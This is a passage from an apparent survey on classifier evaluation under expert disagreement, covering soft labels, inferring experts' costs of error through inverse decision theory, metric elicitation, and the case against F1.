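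Scores against soft labels can reveal improvements that accuracy misses. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) compared classifiers trained on single labels with classifiers trained on an expert's full profile of how well each script type fitted. Accuracy did not differ significantly. On transitional pages, where the expert preferred no single class, training on full profiles reduced the distance from the expert's profile from 0.386 to between 0.271 and 0.275. The distance was measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The single label on those pages is only a convention, so accuracy there gives credit for guessing the convention. The comparison favours classifiers trained to minimise a similar distance, as noted in the study, but merely blurring the single labels during training brought no gain.

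*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) argues that no one measure should take priority, since accuracy and the various distances measure different things. One of its measures, entropy correlation, checks whether a classifier is least certain about the cases that divide people most. The usual test of calibration is a poor substitute because it assesses only the most probable class, as *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) points out.

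### A deployed system makes one decision

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, object that matching the split is the wrong goal for many systems. A platform has to remove a comment or leave it up. Even if a classifier perfectly predicts that 60% of people find the comment toxic, the other 40% will disagree if the platform removes it. Gordon and colleagues therefore return to scoring the single decision against each person's label, but first try to remove the labels that people would not stand by.

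They define an annotator's primary label as the one the annotator would give most often if they labelled the same case attentively many times, with no memory of earlier answers. Let f be the probability that a given label differs from the primary one. With two classes, an annotator who labels a case twice contradicts themselves when exactly one of the two labels is a flip, so the rate of self-contradiction is

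r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

Few datasets contain enough repeats to calculate f for each person and case, so Gordon and colleagues pool the repeats from cases with similar levels of disagreement. If a share s of the labels is positive, the estimated share of primary labels that are positive is then

s* = (s − f) / (1 − 2f),

or zero if s is smaller than f. In a dataset of 1.8 million online comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that 55% to 60% of labels called toxic. That makes f about 0.18, and a six-to-four split becomes roughly 65 to 35. The last step is to draw ten labels per comment from the adjusted shares and calculate any ordinary measure against them.

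The table shows the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the majority label, which would score 100% against a majority-vote key.

| Task | Against everyone's raw labels | Against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of news articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in small photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | 98.7% | 99.7% |

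Gordon and colleagues also tested a real model on toxic comments. Its AUC fell from 0.973 against the majority key to 0.726 against the primary labels, and its recall (the share of toxic labels it matched) fell from 0.827 to 0.499. The paper's abstract gives the fall in AUC as 0.95 to 0.73, but this compares a published model's score with that of the majority-label classifier.

They call the majority-label classifier's scores the highest any classifier could reach, which is true of accuracy but not of every measure. The real model's recall of 0.499 is slightly above the supposed maximum of 0.494, and a classifier that labeled every comment toxic would have a recall of 1.

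The correction for noise is also fairly uncertain. A second way of estimating f, which needs no repeated labels, raises the majority-label classifier's AUC on toxic comments from 0.734 to 0.806. In a check on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, the method closed only 27.4% of the gap between the measured accuracy and the accuracy against those annotators' most frequent labels. It seems to remove some of the noise but leave most of it.

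A stable opinion can also be wrong. A radiologist new to Arizona who mistakes every case of Valley Fever for cancer is consistent, so this method would keep all of those labels. The method also counts every disagreement equally. Gordon and colleagues suggest that future work could weight each type of error separately for each annotator, since some people will barely mind a decision they would not have made.

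### Raters who would accept either answer

The 60% ceiling holds only if the four experts in the minority would reject the majority's label. They may have found both labels reasonable and picked one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the choice of a "judge", a language model that grades the output of other systems. Developers usually pick the judge that agrees best with human ratings, which usually come from raters who had to choose one answer.

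If 60 of 100 raters call each of two comments toxic, the comments have the same soft label, but the raters may differ in which answers they would accept. On the first comment, every rater might accept only the answer they chose, so calling it toxic satisfies 60 raters. On the second, 20 raters might accept only "toxic" while the other 80 find both answers reasonable and split evenly when forced to choose, so calling it toxic satisfies all 100. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal which sets of answers raters would accept unless the options cover every combination, for example with a "maybe" option for raters who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. Otherwise, infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same votes.

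Guerdan and colleagues then compared ways of choosing a judge, using 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models. Judges chosen by agreement with forced choices performed as much as 31% worse in use than judges chosen by agreement with the full sets of acceptable answers. The human data contained only forced choices, so they simulated the sets by varying the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. The loss in practice therefore depends on how often people would accept both answers, which the experiment didn't measure. While that probability stayed below about 0.2 to 0.3, choosing judges by the KL divergence from the human soft labels to the judge's worked almost as well as using the full sets. Ordinary soft labels are a reasonable fallback when few raters would accept both answers. When more would, having people rate about 100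 items both ways, as forced choices and as full sets, recovered most of the loss.

### Imitating the group or the individual

In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an automatic judge should learn from a whole panel or from one expert at a time. They collected 3,109 expert scores on about 300 product ideas. The experts' agreement on exact scores was often close to chance and sometimes below it. The researchers gave some automatic judges examples scored by the expert whose scores they had to predict, and gave others examples scored by different experts.

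The personalised judges were usually closer to the expert. Hirota and colleagues also checked this on a coarser task by comparing the ideas that each judge and expert rated above their own median. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.594 to 0.714 for technical validity and from 0.567 to 0.648 for market size. Examples from the same expert would not have helped if the experts' disagreement had been only noise.

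But overlap fell from 0.759 to 0.715 with personalising for innovativeness, where the experts agreed more than on most criteria, so pooling their examples probably did little harm. Personalising also gave mixed results for competitive advantage, where the experts hardly agreed. Perhaps their scores on that criterion followed no stable standard that a judge could learn. The test also measured success by agreement with one expert, which favours a judge trained on that expert. A company that needs one decision from its panel still has to combine the personalised scores.

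The rule for combining scores can change the final ranking. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, ranked four language models on 253 answers that Japanese companies gave to investors. Each answer had a single correct label, so the rankings they combined came from five metrics and fifteen model settings, not from different experts. All three combining rules put Claude first and GPT second. The Borda count, which awards points for each place, and Ranked Pairs, which starts from the clearest pairwise wins, both put Gemini third and Qwen fourth. Bradley–Terry, which estimates a strength for each model from its wins, put Qwen third and Gemini fourth.

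The three rules gave the same ranking once Chang and colleagues removed two weak metrics. One metric gave full credit for near misses, so always guessing the most common label scored 91%. The other depended on a class with only two examples. This agreement is weak evidence that the ranking is correct, because the rules also agreed when only exact accuracy was left out, but with Qwen ahead of Gemini. In the basic setting, Gemini's accuracy of 55.3% and Qwen's of 54.2% were too close to separate with 253 cases, so it is safest to report a tie.

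### A share of votes is not a probability

A soft label can differ from the probability that the case is positive, so a label of 0.6 may not mean a 60% chance. For example, the three clinicians with cost parameters of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 agree on the probability of disease in each of their 1,000 films, but the soft labels computed from their votes differ from those probabilities.

| Probability of disease | Films | Average probability | Share of clinicians who say "positive" |
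|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 400 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 200 | 15% | 33% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 200 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.6 or more | 200 | 80% | 100% |

A classifier that reported the average probability for each group would have a Manhattan distance of 0.30 from the soft labels, while one that reported the vote shares would have a perfect score. But the second classifier would overstate the number of patients with disease as much as Dawid and Skene's algorithm does.

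Scoring the classifier against each clinician and averaging the results has the same problem. With the linear measure from earlier, the vote share s replaces the probability q(x) in the threshold rule, so the best-scoring label is positive whenever s is at least c. If the hospital sets c at 0.2, this score rewards a positive label for the 200 films in the second row, because their vote share of 33% is above 20%. But their actual probability of disease is below 20%, so a negative label has the lower expected cost.

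The meaning of a vote share depends on why the experts differ. If a platform wants to know how many readers find a comment toxic, the share of annotators who say so is a direct estimate, as long as the annotators resemble the readers. If ten experts differ only through rare, independent slips, a six-to-four split makes the majority's answer almost certain, not 60% likely. If the three clinicians differ only in their thresholds, one positive vote out of three means that the probability of disease is at least 0.1 and below 0.2, but only someone who knows the thresholds can work out that range.

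## How can an expert's costs of error be inferred from their labels?

An expert who follows the threshold rule labels a case positive when its probability q(x) reaches their cost parameter c. Anyone who knows the probabilities can therefore infer c from the labels, and with it the expert's performance measure. This is called inverse decision theory.

### A range of costs from a screening procedure

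The method comes from research on cervical cancer screening. Kalatu Davies wrote a doctoral thesis on it at Rice University in 2005, and *Inverse decision theory* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2006) explains why medicine needed it. Doctors need the probabilities of disease and the loss from each mistake to find the best procedure. They can estimate the probabilities from data, but they struggle to put a number on losses that include both money and harm to patients. But if they already agree on a procedure, a statistician can work out which losses would make it the best choice.

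The screening procedure starts with a Pap smear, in which a laboratory examines cells from a woman's cervix. If it is positive, a doctor inspects the cervix through a magnifying instrument (a colposcopy). If that is also positive, she has a biopsy, and she is treated if the biopsy is positive. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004), in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening*, assumed that this procedure was optimal. They took the tests' error rates from the literature and a sample of 624 women. Each alternative procedure then gives an inequality, because the accepted procedure's average cost must be no higher than the alternative's.

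For example, doctors could skip the biopsy and treat every woman with a positive colposcopy. This would be better if the net loss from treating a healthy woman were less than 1.4 times the cost of a biopsy, so doctors who insist on the biopsy must think the loss is at least that large. The figure depends on how many of these women are healthy, because all of them have the biopsy but only the healthy ones avoid needless treatment as a result. If biopsies never erred, a figure of 1.4 would mean that about 71% of the women (1/1.4) were healthy.

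Together, the inequalities define a region of possible costs. Swartz and colleagues summarise it with a cost-benefit ratio, c/(1 − c), which is the net cost of treating a healthy person divided by the net benefit of treating a sick one. The ratio must be at least 0.0862, so c must be at least 0.08. The procedure therefore makes sense only to someone who thinks a missed lesion is at most 11.6 times as bad as a needless treatment.

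This inference depends on the procedure being optimal, and the same group of researchers reached opposite conclusions about that. The 2006 article found evidence that it is optimal. *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007) found that it is "probably not optimal" and that a biopsy for every woman with a positive smear would be better. If so, the inferred range need not contain anybody's actual costs. Davies and colleagues suggest that the calculation is still useful then, because doctors can judge whether the losses that would justify the procedure are reasonable. But to do that, doctors need an independent opinion about the losses, which the method was supposed to provide.

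The answer was a range because a few yes-or-no tests produce only a few different probabilities of disease, and moving the threshold between two neighbouring probabilities doesn't change anyone's treatment.

### Finding where the labels switch

Laidlaw and Russell applied the idea to one expert who labels many varied cases. A positive label means that c ≤ q(x), and a negative one means that c > q(x). The analyst sorts the cases by their probability q(x) and looks for the point where the labels switch from negative to positive. Any value above the highest probability among the cases labelled negative, and no higher than the lowest among those labelled positive, is an acceptable estimate of c.

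Suppose the clinician with c = 0.2 labels seven chest films whose probabilities of disease are 0.03, 0.08, 0.12, 0.17, 0.22, 0.35 and 0.70. The clinician labels the first four negative and the other three positive, so c is above 0.17 and at most 0.22. Only the films at 0.17 and 0.22 determine this range. The clinician therefore considers a missed case between 3.5 and 4.9 times as bad as a false alarm.

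An analyst who only wants to predict the clinician's labels doesn't need such an exact estimate of c. If hardly any films have probabilities near the threshold, even a badly wrong estimate predicts nearly every label correctly. Laidlaw and Russell give several reasons for wanting to know c itself. A hospital can use it to check whether doctors follow guidelines on trading off errors, and to predict their decisions when the mix of patients changes.

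### How many labels are enough?

Suppose the analyst wants an estimate within ε of the true c, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The estimate is close enough if the sample contains at least one case with a probability up to ε above c and at least one up to ε below it. Let p_c be the density of cases around the threshold, so that each of these two bands contains at least a share p_c ε of all cases. The chance that m random cases all miss a given band is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−m p_c ε). It is enough if this is at most δ/2 for each band, which gives

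m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε),

where log is the natural logarithm. If q is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and with ε = δ = 0.05 the formula gives 73.8, so 74 labels suffice. Extra confidence is cheap: lowering δ to 0.01 raises the number to 106. Lowering ε to 0.01 instead raises it to 369.

Low probabilities are the most common among the three clinicians' 1,000 films, so the films are not spread evenly overall. The table is based on an even spread within each of the four groups, with ε and δ again set at 0.05.

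| Clinician's c | Density p_c near the threshold | Labels that suffice | How many times as bad a miss is, for c ± 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 37 | 5.7 to 19 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 148 | 3 to 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 148 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

An error of 0.05 in estimating c matters much more when c is small, as it often is in medicine. For the clinician whose c is 0.1, an estimate within 0.01 would take 185 labels. It would narrow the range to one kind of mistake being between 8 and 10 times as bad as the other.

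Whether this precision is worth having depends on the decision. One of the hospital's classifiers makes 2 misses and 20 false alarms, and the other makes 6 misses and 5 false alarms. Their ranking reverses at c = 4/19, or about 0.21. Estimating c to within 0.05 is enough to tell which classifier the clinicians at 0.1 and 0.6 should prefer. For the clinician at 0.2, the estimate has to be within 0.01, which takes 738 labels. But that clinician only slightly prefers one classifier, so choosing the other would do little harm.

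No other method can do much better in general. Laidlaw and Russell prove that, for any method, some sets of cases require at least log(1/(2δ)) / (8 p_c ε) labels. With p_c = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, this is at least 6 labels. The gap between 6 and 74 is wide, but both bounds grow in proportion to 1/(p_c ε), so halving the error takes about twice as many labels. The proof compares two experts with cost parameters of 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε, who disagree only on cases between their thresholds. If the sample contains no such case, their labels are identical, and any estimate is wrong by at least ε for one of them.

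For the same reason, an analyst learns nothing about c from cases where the answer is certain. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller who tests negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly accurate test. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, however they weigh public health against freedom of movement. A traveller with some symptoms and no test result is a more informative case, because people who weigh health and freedom differently will decide differently. Developers often remove ambiguous cases from a dataset because experts disagree about them, but those cases are needed to estimate costs. They are probably also the hardest to judge, as Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge.

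### Experts who make mistakes

A single mistaken label can make the basic estimate impossible. If the clinician with c = 0.2 accidentally labels the film at 0.35 negative, that label implies that c is above 0.35. But the positive label on the film at 0.22 implies that c is at most 0.22, so no value of c fits both labels.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that c cannot be identified by assuming only that the expert's decisions are close to optimal, however many labels there are. For example, if the clinician with c = 0.2 mistakenly used a threshold of 0.25, their expected loss would rise by less than 1%, because the mislabelled films are close calls. The clinician would be unlikely to learn from experience to correct the mistake, and the analyst would estimate c at 0.25. Even a precisely measured threshold may therefore give only a rough estimate of c.

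Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023) handle slips in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* by treating the threshold as random. They assume only that an expert is more likely to label a case positive the higher its probability is, and prove that any such expert behaves like someone who draws a new threshold for each case. For example, an expert who gives the wrong label a quarter of the time acts as if their threshold were 0 for a quarter of the cases, 1 for another quarter, and c for the other half. The median threshold is still c, so the analyst looks for the probability at which positive and negative labels are equally common. The labels alone don't show whether the threshold varies because the expert slips or because they weigh the errors differently from case to case.

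They tested this on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases, using simulated experts who saw a random subset of the 30 features. With 15 features, the basic estimate was off by 0.176 on average after 15 labels and by 0.174 after 30. Their own method, which also chooses which cases to show, was off by 0.063 and 0.046. The basic estimate did no better when the simulated experts saw all 30 features (0.194 and 0.195), probably because most tumours in the dataset are easy to classify, so few cases are near any threshold. No human experts took part, so it is unclear how well either method works with real experts' mistakes.

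### Experts who ignore some of the information

Some experts make systematic errors. Laidlaw and Russell model them as choosing the best rule they can from a restricted set. For example, a busy emergency-room doctor might use only blood pressure and heart rate to decide whom to treat for a heart attack, and ignore the electrocardiogram.

An analyst who knows the restriction can correct for it by replacing q(x) with what the paper calls the induced posterior probability. This is the highest cost parameter at which an expert limited to those rules would still label case x positive. For the busy doctor, it is the probability of a heart attack given blood pressure and heart rate. Suppose this is 15% for some patient, but a normal electrocardiogram lowers the full probability to 4%. If the doctor treats the patient, an analyst using the full probability concludes that c is at most 0.04, and so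 that the doctor considers a missed heart attack at least 24 times as bad as a needless treatment. An analyst using the induced probability correctly concludes only that c is at most 0.15.

The rest of the method stays the same, including the number of labels, but p_c now measures the density of induced probabilities. The method does require that raising c can switch the expert's labels only from positive to negative. Rules based on a fixed set of features satisfy this requirement.

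The model covers experts who lack some information but correctly interpret what they have. For example, it would fit a radiologist in Arizona who can't tell Valley Fever from cancer but knows how common each is there. A radiologist who has just arrived and still assumes that white spots on the lungs usually mean cancer would fall outside the model, because their threshold is wrong even for the features they use.

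Often the analyst doesn't know what the expert ignores, and has to work out the restriction and c together. The number of labels that suffice then grows roughly as

(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c,

where d measures how many different rules the expert might be using, and α measures how abruptly one set of rules can stop imitating another as c changes. Halving the error now takes up to four times as many labels instead of twice as many.

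The extra factor arises because a difference in information can nearly cancel the effect of a difference in costs. Two fully informed experts whose cost parameters differ by ε disagree on a share of cases proportional to ε. Laidlaw and Russell construct two experts who use different features and whose cost parameters differ by at least 2ε, but who disagree on only a 20 p_c ε² share of cases. With p_c = 0.1, that is one case in 200 when ε is 0.05, and one in 5,000 when ε is 0.01. The analyst can't tell the two experts apart until the sample includes a case on which they disagree.

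The cancellation can be complete. In another example from the paper, one expert has c = 2/5 and looks only at one measurement, while the other has c = 3/5 and looks only at a second. The two measurements always have the same sign, and each expert labels a case positive when their measurement is positive, so their labels are always identical. Yet one expert thinks a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the other thinks the reverse. The theorem excludes such examples by requiring α to be finite, but an analyst can't tell from the labels whether it is. Asking the experts what they look at would help more than collecting more labels.

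The search is manageable if the expert uses only a few features. When the expert uses s of n recorded features, the number of labels required grows in proportion to s log n, so doubling the number of recorded features requires few additional labels.

### Different costs for different groups

An expert may weigh errors differently for different people. Laidlaw and Russell ask whether a doctor applies the same standard to patients with and without insurance. To test this, the analyst splits the labels by group and estimates c separately for each. Suppose the doctor treats insured patients when the probability of a heart attack is at least 10%, and uninsured patients when it is at least 20%. A missed heart attack then counts nine times as much as a needless treatment for insured patients and four times as much for uninsured ones. Each group needs as many labels as a single estimate would, and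 if each estimate may be off by up to 0.05, only a gap of more than 0.1 is convincing evidence that the standards differ.

Simpler tests of fairness can miss this. Consider the following patients, for whom the doctor uses the same two thresholds.

| | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Insured (threshold 10%) | Half at 15%, half at 45% | All at 6% |
| Uninsured (threshold 20%) | All at 30% | A quarter at 15%, the rest at 3% |

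The doctor treats an insured patient with a 15% chance of a heart attack but not an uninsured patient with the same chance. Comparing outcomes would still suggest that the doctor is fair, because in both groups 30% of the treated patients and 6% of the untreated ones are having a heart attack. Conversely, a doctor who applies the same threshold to two groups can have very different success rates in them if one group has more patients far above the threshold.

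The same example is a counterexample to part of a lemma in the paper. The lemma concerns group calibration, a fairness standard under which decisions must follow from a score, and people with the same score must be equally likely to be truly positive whichever group they belong to. Laidlaw and Russell prove that a doctor with equal cost parameters meets this standard. They also state that a doctor with unequal ones violates it whenever some cases fall between the two thresholds. But their proof treats the groups as if they had the same spread of probabilities. In the table the spreads differ, and a score with two values, "treated" and "not treated", meets the standard despite the double threshold. The cost parameters are therefore worth comparing whatever they imply about calibration.

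This test is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. If uninsured patients have less complete medical records, a model trained on those records may misestimate their risk, and the doctor's threshold for them will then appear higher or lower than it is.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Laidlaw and Russell assume that both the analyst and the expert know q(x), but concede that this is rarely true in practice. An error in the expert's beliefs can have the same effect on the labels as a difference in costs. Suppose a clinician has c = 0.2 but overestimates the odds of disease by a factor of two. They label a film positive when they believe the odds are at least 1 to 4, which happens when the true odds are at least 1 to 8, or a probability of 11%. The analyst concludes that this clinician considers a miss eight times as bad as a false alarm, when the real figure is four. Collecting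 more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. Separating beliefs from costs requires more information, such as the clinician's own probability estimates.

*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) addresses the same gap by inferring people's beliefs, rather than their costs of error, from their choices between two answers. It finds that if people choose without noise, infinitely many beliefs fit the optimal pattern of choices. Noise helps in principle, because how quickly choices change with the evidence then provides information about beliefs. In practice, it can still be hard to tell a person with correct beliefs and noisy choices from one with wrong beliefs.

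The probabilities must also come from a source other than the experts' labels. If an analyst used the share of positive votes among the three clinicians as q, the clinician at 0.1 would appear to have a c of at most 1/3, the one at 0.2 a c between 1/3 and 2/3, and the one at 0.6 a c above 2/3. Any three clinicians with different thresholds would get the same three ranges, provided some films had probabilities between each pair of thresholds, so the analyst could rank the clinicians by c but not estimate their costs.

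Follow-up tests are a better source, but in ordinary practice patients tend to get a biopsy only after a positive result. Davies and colleagues had a smear, a colposcopy and a biopsy result for every woman in their data, which made it possible to estimate how often each test misses disease.

### When the threshold is not a cost, or there is no correct answer

Experts may also not minimise expected loss. Someone who gives small probabilities too much weight will treat a 5% risk as if it were larger, and so will appear more worried about missed cases than they are. The estimated threshold would still predict their labels, but a performance measure based on it would include their misjudgment.

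A less serious departure is that some doctors may care about what would have happened under a different decision, and regret a death more if treatment would have prevented it. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) proves that with only two possible decisions, such a loss ranks decision rules in the same order as some ordinary loss, as long as it is a sum of separate terms for the outcomes of each decision. An analyst could then recover the ordinary loss, but not the doctor's reasons for it.

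Experts often also decide whether to order another test before they label a case, as in cervical screening. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers a decision maker who gathers evidence at a cost and chooses when to stop. It uses decisions made in several environments to infer the costs of misclassification relative to the cost of one more observation. The result is a set of possible values, as it was for the cervical procedure.

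None of these extensions helps if the category has no settled meaning, because q(x) is the probability of a correct answer, so a correct answer has to exist. Even in the cervical data, "disease" meant the consensus of at least two readings of the biopsy, with a third when they disagreed. In the study by Li and colleagues, one radiologist marked atelectasis on far more films than the others did. The method would attribute this to an unusual fear of missing atelectasis, but the radiologist may have used a broader definition.

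For toxic comments, an analyst could define q as the share of readers who find a comment toxic. A moderator's threshold would then be the value of q at which they remove a comment. This threshold would reflect the moderator's view of how much weight a minority of readers should have, not their view of the cost of an error.

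## Can experts be asked directly which measure they want?

Most experts can say which of two classifiers they would rather use, even though few can put a number on c. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) used such choices in a method they called metric elicitation, described in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*. The expert sees the confusion matrices of two classifiers and picks the better one, and a series of these answers reveals the expert's performance measure. For example, the hospital's two classifiers tie at c = 4/19 (about 0.21), so a clinician with a linear measure who prefers the one with fewer misses must have a c below that value.

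### Searching for the best threshold

The analyst should only show experts matrices that some classifier could produce. To get them, the analyst starts with a model that estimates q(x) for each case, then varies the threshold at which a case counts as positive. At a threshold of 0, every case counts as positive. As the threshold rises, false alarms fall and misses increase. For an expert with a linear measure, the classifiers get better until the threshold reaches c and worse after that, so the analyst can find c by looking for the threshold whose matrix the expert likes best.

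Hiranandani and colleagues search over an angle that fixes the weights of the two kinds of correct label. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, search over the threshold itself, which is easier to follow:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Divide it into four equal parts, and compute the confusion matrix at each of the five thresholds that mark them off.
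3. Ask the expert to compare each threshold's matrix with the next one, which takes four questions.
4. Keep the half of the interval that surrounds the expert's favourite. If the favourite is at one end, keep the half at that end.
5. Repeat until the interval is narrow enough, and take its midpoint as the estimate of c.

If the probabilities in the test set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average cost per case at threshold t is (t − c)²/2 above the minimum, so the expert always prefers the threshold closer to c. A clinician with c = 0.2 first prefers 0.25 to 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.5. In the next round the clinician prefers 0.25 again, which narrows the interval to between 0.125 and 0.375. After five rounds and 20 questions, the estimate is 0.203.

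Each round halves the interval, so narrowing it to a width of ε takes 4 × log₂(1/ε) questions, with the logarithm rounded up. The table compares this number with inverse decision theory, using the same even spread of cases and 95% confidence for the labels.

| Largest error in c | Questions, if every answer is right | Labels that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 74 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 369 |
| 0.001 | 36 | 3,689 |

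Hiranandani and colleagues prove that with any method, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to log(1/ε). If the measure is known to be linear, the analyst can avoid the factor of four by showing the expert two matrices that tie at the midpoint of the interval, as the hospital's classifiers tie at 4/19. One question then halves the interval. The longer procedure also works for nonlinear measures, as long as they have a single peak.

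### Wrong answers and small test sets

Experts will sometimes give wrong answers. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that this happens only when the scores of the two classifiers differ by less than some amount s. They prove that the error in the recovered weights is then at most

√2 ε + (2/k₀) √(2k₁s),

where k₀ and k₁ are lower and upper bounds on the density of cases near the best threshold. The square root is bad news, and it arises because the peak is flat. With evenly spread cases, moving the threshold 0.045 away from c raises the average cost by only 0.001 per case. To halve this part of the error, the expert has to notice differences a quarter of the size.

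The assumption leaves out careless answers to easy questions, which can do more damage because the search never returns to an interval it has discarded. If the clinician with c = 0.2 accidentally picks 0.5 over 0.25 in the first round, the search continues between 0.25 and 0.75 and ends at about 0.27. A miss then appears to be 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm, although the clinician thinks it is four times as bad. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, in *Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation*, suggest repeating each question and taking the majority answer. If each answer is right 90% of the time, the chance of 20 right answers in a row is 12%. Asking each question three times raises that to 57% but takes 60 questions, and it doesn't help if the expert misreads the matrices the same way each time.

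Even if every answer is right, a small test set causes errors because it yields only a limited number of different confusion matrices. In the 2019 experiments, a computer answered the questions according to 28 known measures. With 19,020 cases, the search missed the true angle by more than 0.11 radians (an error in c of roughly 0.05 to 0.11) for 0% or 7% of the measures, depending on a setting of the probability model. With 569 breast tumours, it missed by more than 0.11 radians for 7% or 43% of them.

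### Ratio measures and many classes

F1 is a ratio of two linear expressions, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Hiranandani and colleagues recover such linear-fractional measures by running the search twice. One search finds the best achievable classifier and the other finds the worst, and each also gives the rate at which the expert trades one kind of error for the other at that point. A computer then looks for a ratio that fits both results, with no further questions to the expert. The search for the worst classifier seems awkward, since an expert would have to choose between classifiers that label a case positive when its probability of being positive is low.

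In simulations, the method recovered F1 only approximately, even though the numerator was known to contain only true positives. The coefficients in the denominator were clearly wrong, but the ratio of the recovered score to F1 was nearly constant across many confusion matrices (mean 0.92, standard deviation 0.03). With real data, the best classifier under the recovered measure differed from the best under the true measure for two of six ratio measures.

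With more than two classes, the number of weights grows. If only correct labels matter, each class has one weight, and the analyst can compare two classes at a time using classifiers that never predict any other class. If the kind of mistake also matters, each possible confusion of one class with another needs its own weight, and the search adjusts these weights in turn. The numbers below are for a tolerance of 0.01. Hiranandani and colleagues report the numbers for three and four classes, and the numbers for five come from their formulas.

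| Classes | Questions, one weight per class | Questions, one weight per kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 320 |
| 4 | 84 | 704 |
| 5 | 112 | 1,216 |

At 20 seconds per question, 704 questions would take almost four hours. The experts were simulated, and the search recovered their weights almost exactly. Real data again made the task harder. With 78,823 recordings of vehicles in three classes, the search recovered all 100 random sets of class weights to within 0.12.

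*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) covers still more complicated measures, with squared terms that can penalise a large gap between two groups' error rates. Hiranandani (2021) explains in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* that such a measure is nearly linear in any small region, so the method for linear measures can recover it piece by piece.

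### Different measures with the same threshold

An expert who maximises F1 and one who minimises a linear cost can have exactly the same threshold. Let F* be the highest F1 that any classifier achieves on a set of cases, and let P be the number of truly positive cases. Since P = TP + FN, every classifier satisfies

2TP ≤ F* × (TP + FP + P),

and the best one satisfies it with equality. Rearranging gives

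(2 − F*) × TP − F* × FP ≤ F* × P.

The right-hand side is fixed, so the classifier with the highest F1 also maximises the left-hand side. The left-hand side is a linear measure with a penalty of F* for a false alarm and 2 − F* for a miss. Scaling these penalties to sum to 1 gives c = F*/2, which is therefore also the best threshold for F1.

If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest possible F1 is 0.764. An expert who maximises F1 then labels a case positive when its probability is at least 0.382, and so does an expert who uses a linear measure with c = 0.382. Because their labels agree on every case, neither inverse decision theory nor a search for the best threshold can distinguish the two measures. This is why the method for ratio measures also needs the worst classifier.

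Labels from a different population would separate these experts. If the disease is rarer and the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the highest F1 is 0.5 and the F1 expert's threshold drops to 0.25, while the expert with fixed costs stays at 0.382. A well-chosen question would also separate them. Suppose 100 of 200 patients are sick and the experts must choose between a classifier that calls everyone positive and one that finds 51 of the sick patients with 9 false alarms. The first has the higher F1 (0.67 against 0.64), but the second has the lower cost under the linear measure (33.7 against 38.2).

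### Does a rational measure have to be linear?

Metric elicitation accepts whatever measure the expert's answers imply, but Dyrland and colleagues would reject some of those measures as irrational. They argue that a measure should be linear because each label brings its own gain or loss. This argument rests on the standard result that a rational decision maker acts as if each outcome had a value and maximises the expected value. An increasing function of a linear measure is also acceptable, since it ranks classifiers the same way. This standard rules out precision (the share of positive labels that are right) and F1. It allows accuracy, recall and specificity, though each suits only certain gains and losses.

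F1 fails because its weights depend on how well the classifier does. By the same algebra as above, a classifier whose F1 is F gains as much from finding one more sick patient as it would lose from (2 − F)/F more false alarms. A miss therefore counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm when F1 is 0.2, but only 1.5 times as bad when it is 0.8. There is no obvious reason why the harm to a patient with a missed cancer should depend on how well the classifier did with other patients. F1 also never treats a false alarm as worse than a miss, since F can't exceed 1. In the factory that sorts electronic components, a false alarm was ten times as costly as a miss, so it is not surprising that choosing by F1 led to the classifier that lost money.

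The consequences of different cases are sometimes linked, as on the ward with ten free beds, but this doesn't justify F1 either. Suppose nurses respond to a smaller share of alarms when more of them are false. If that share equals the classifier's precision, the number of patients they help is TP²/(TP + FP), which is a different formula from F1. Such links are a reason to work out how the cases depend on each other, and F1 would be the right measure only by coincidence.

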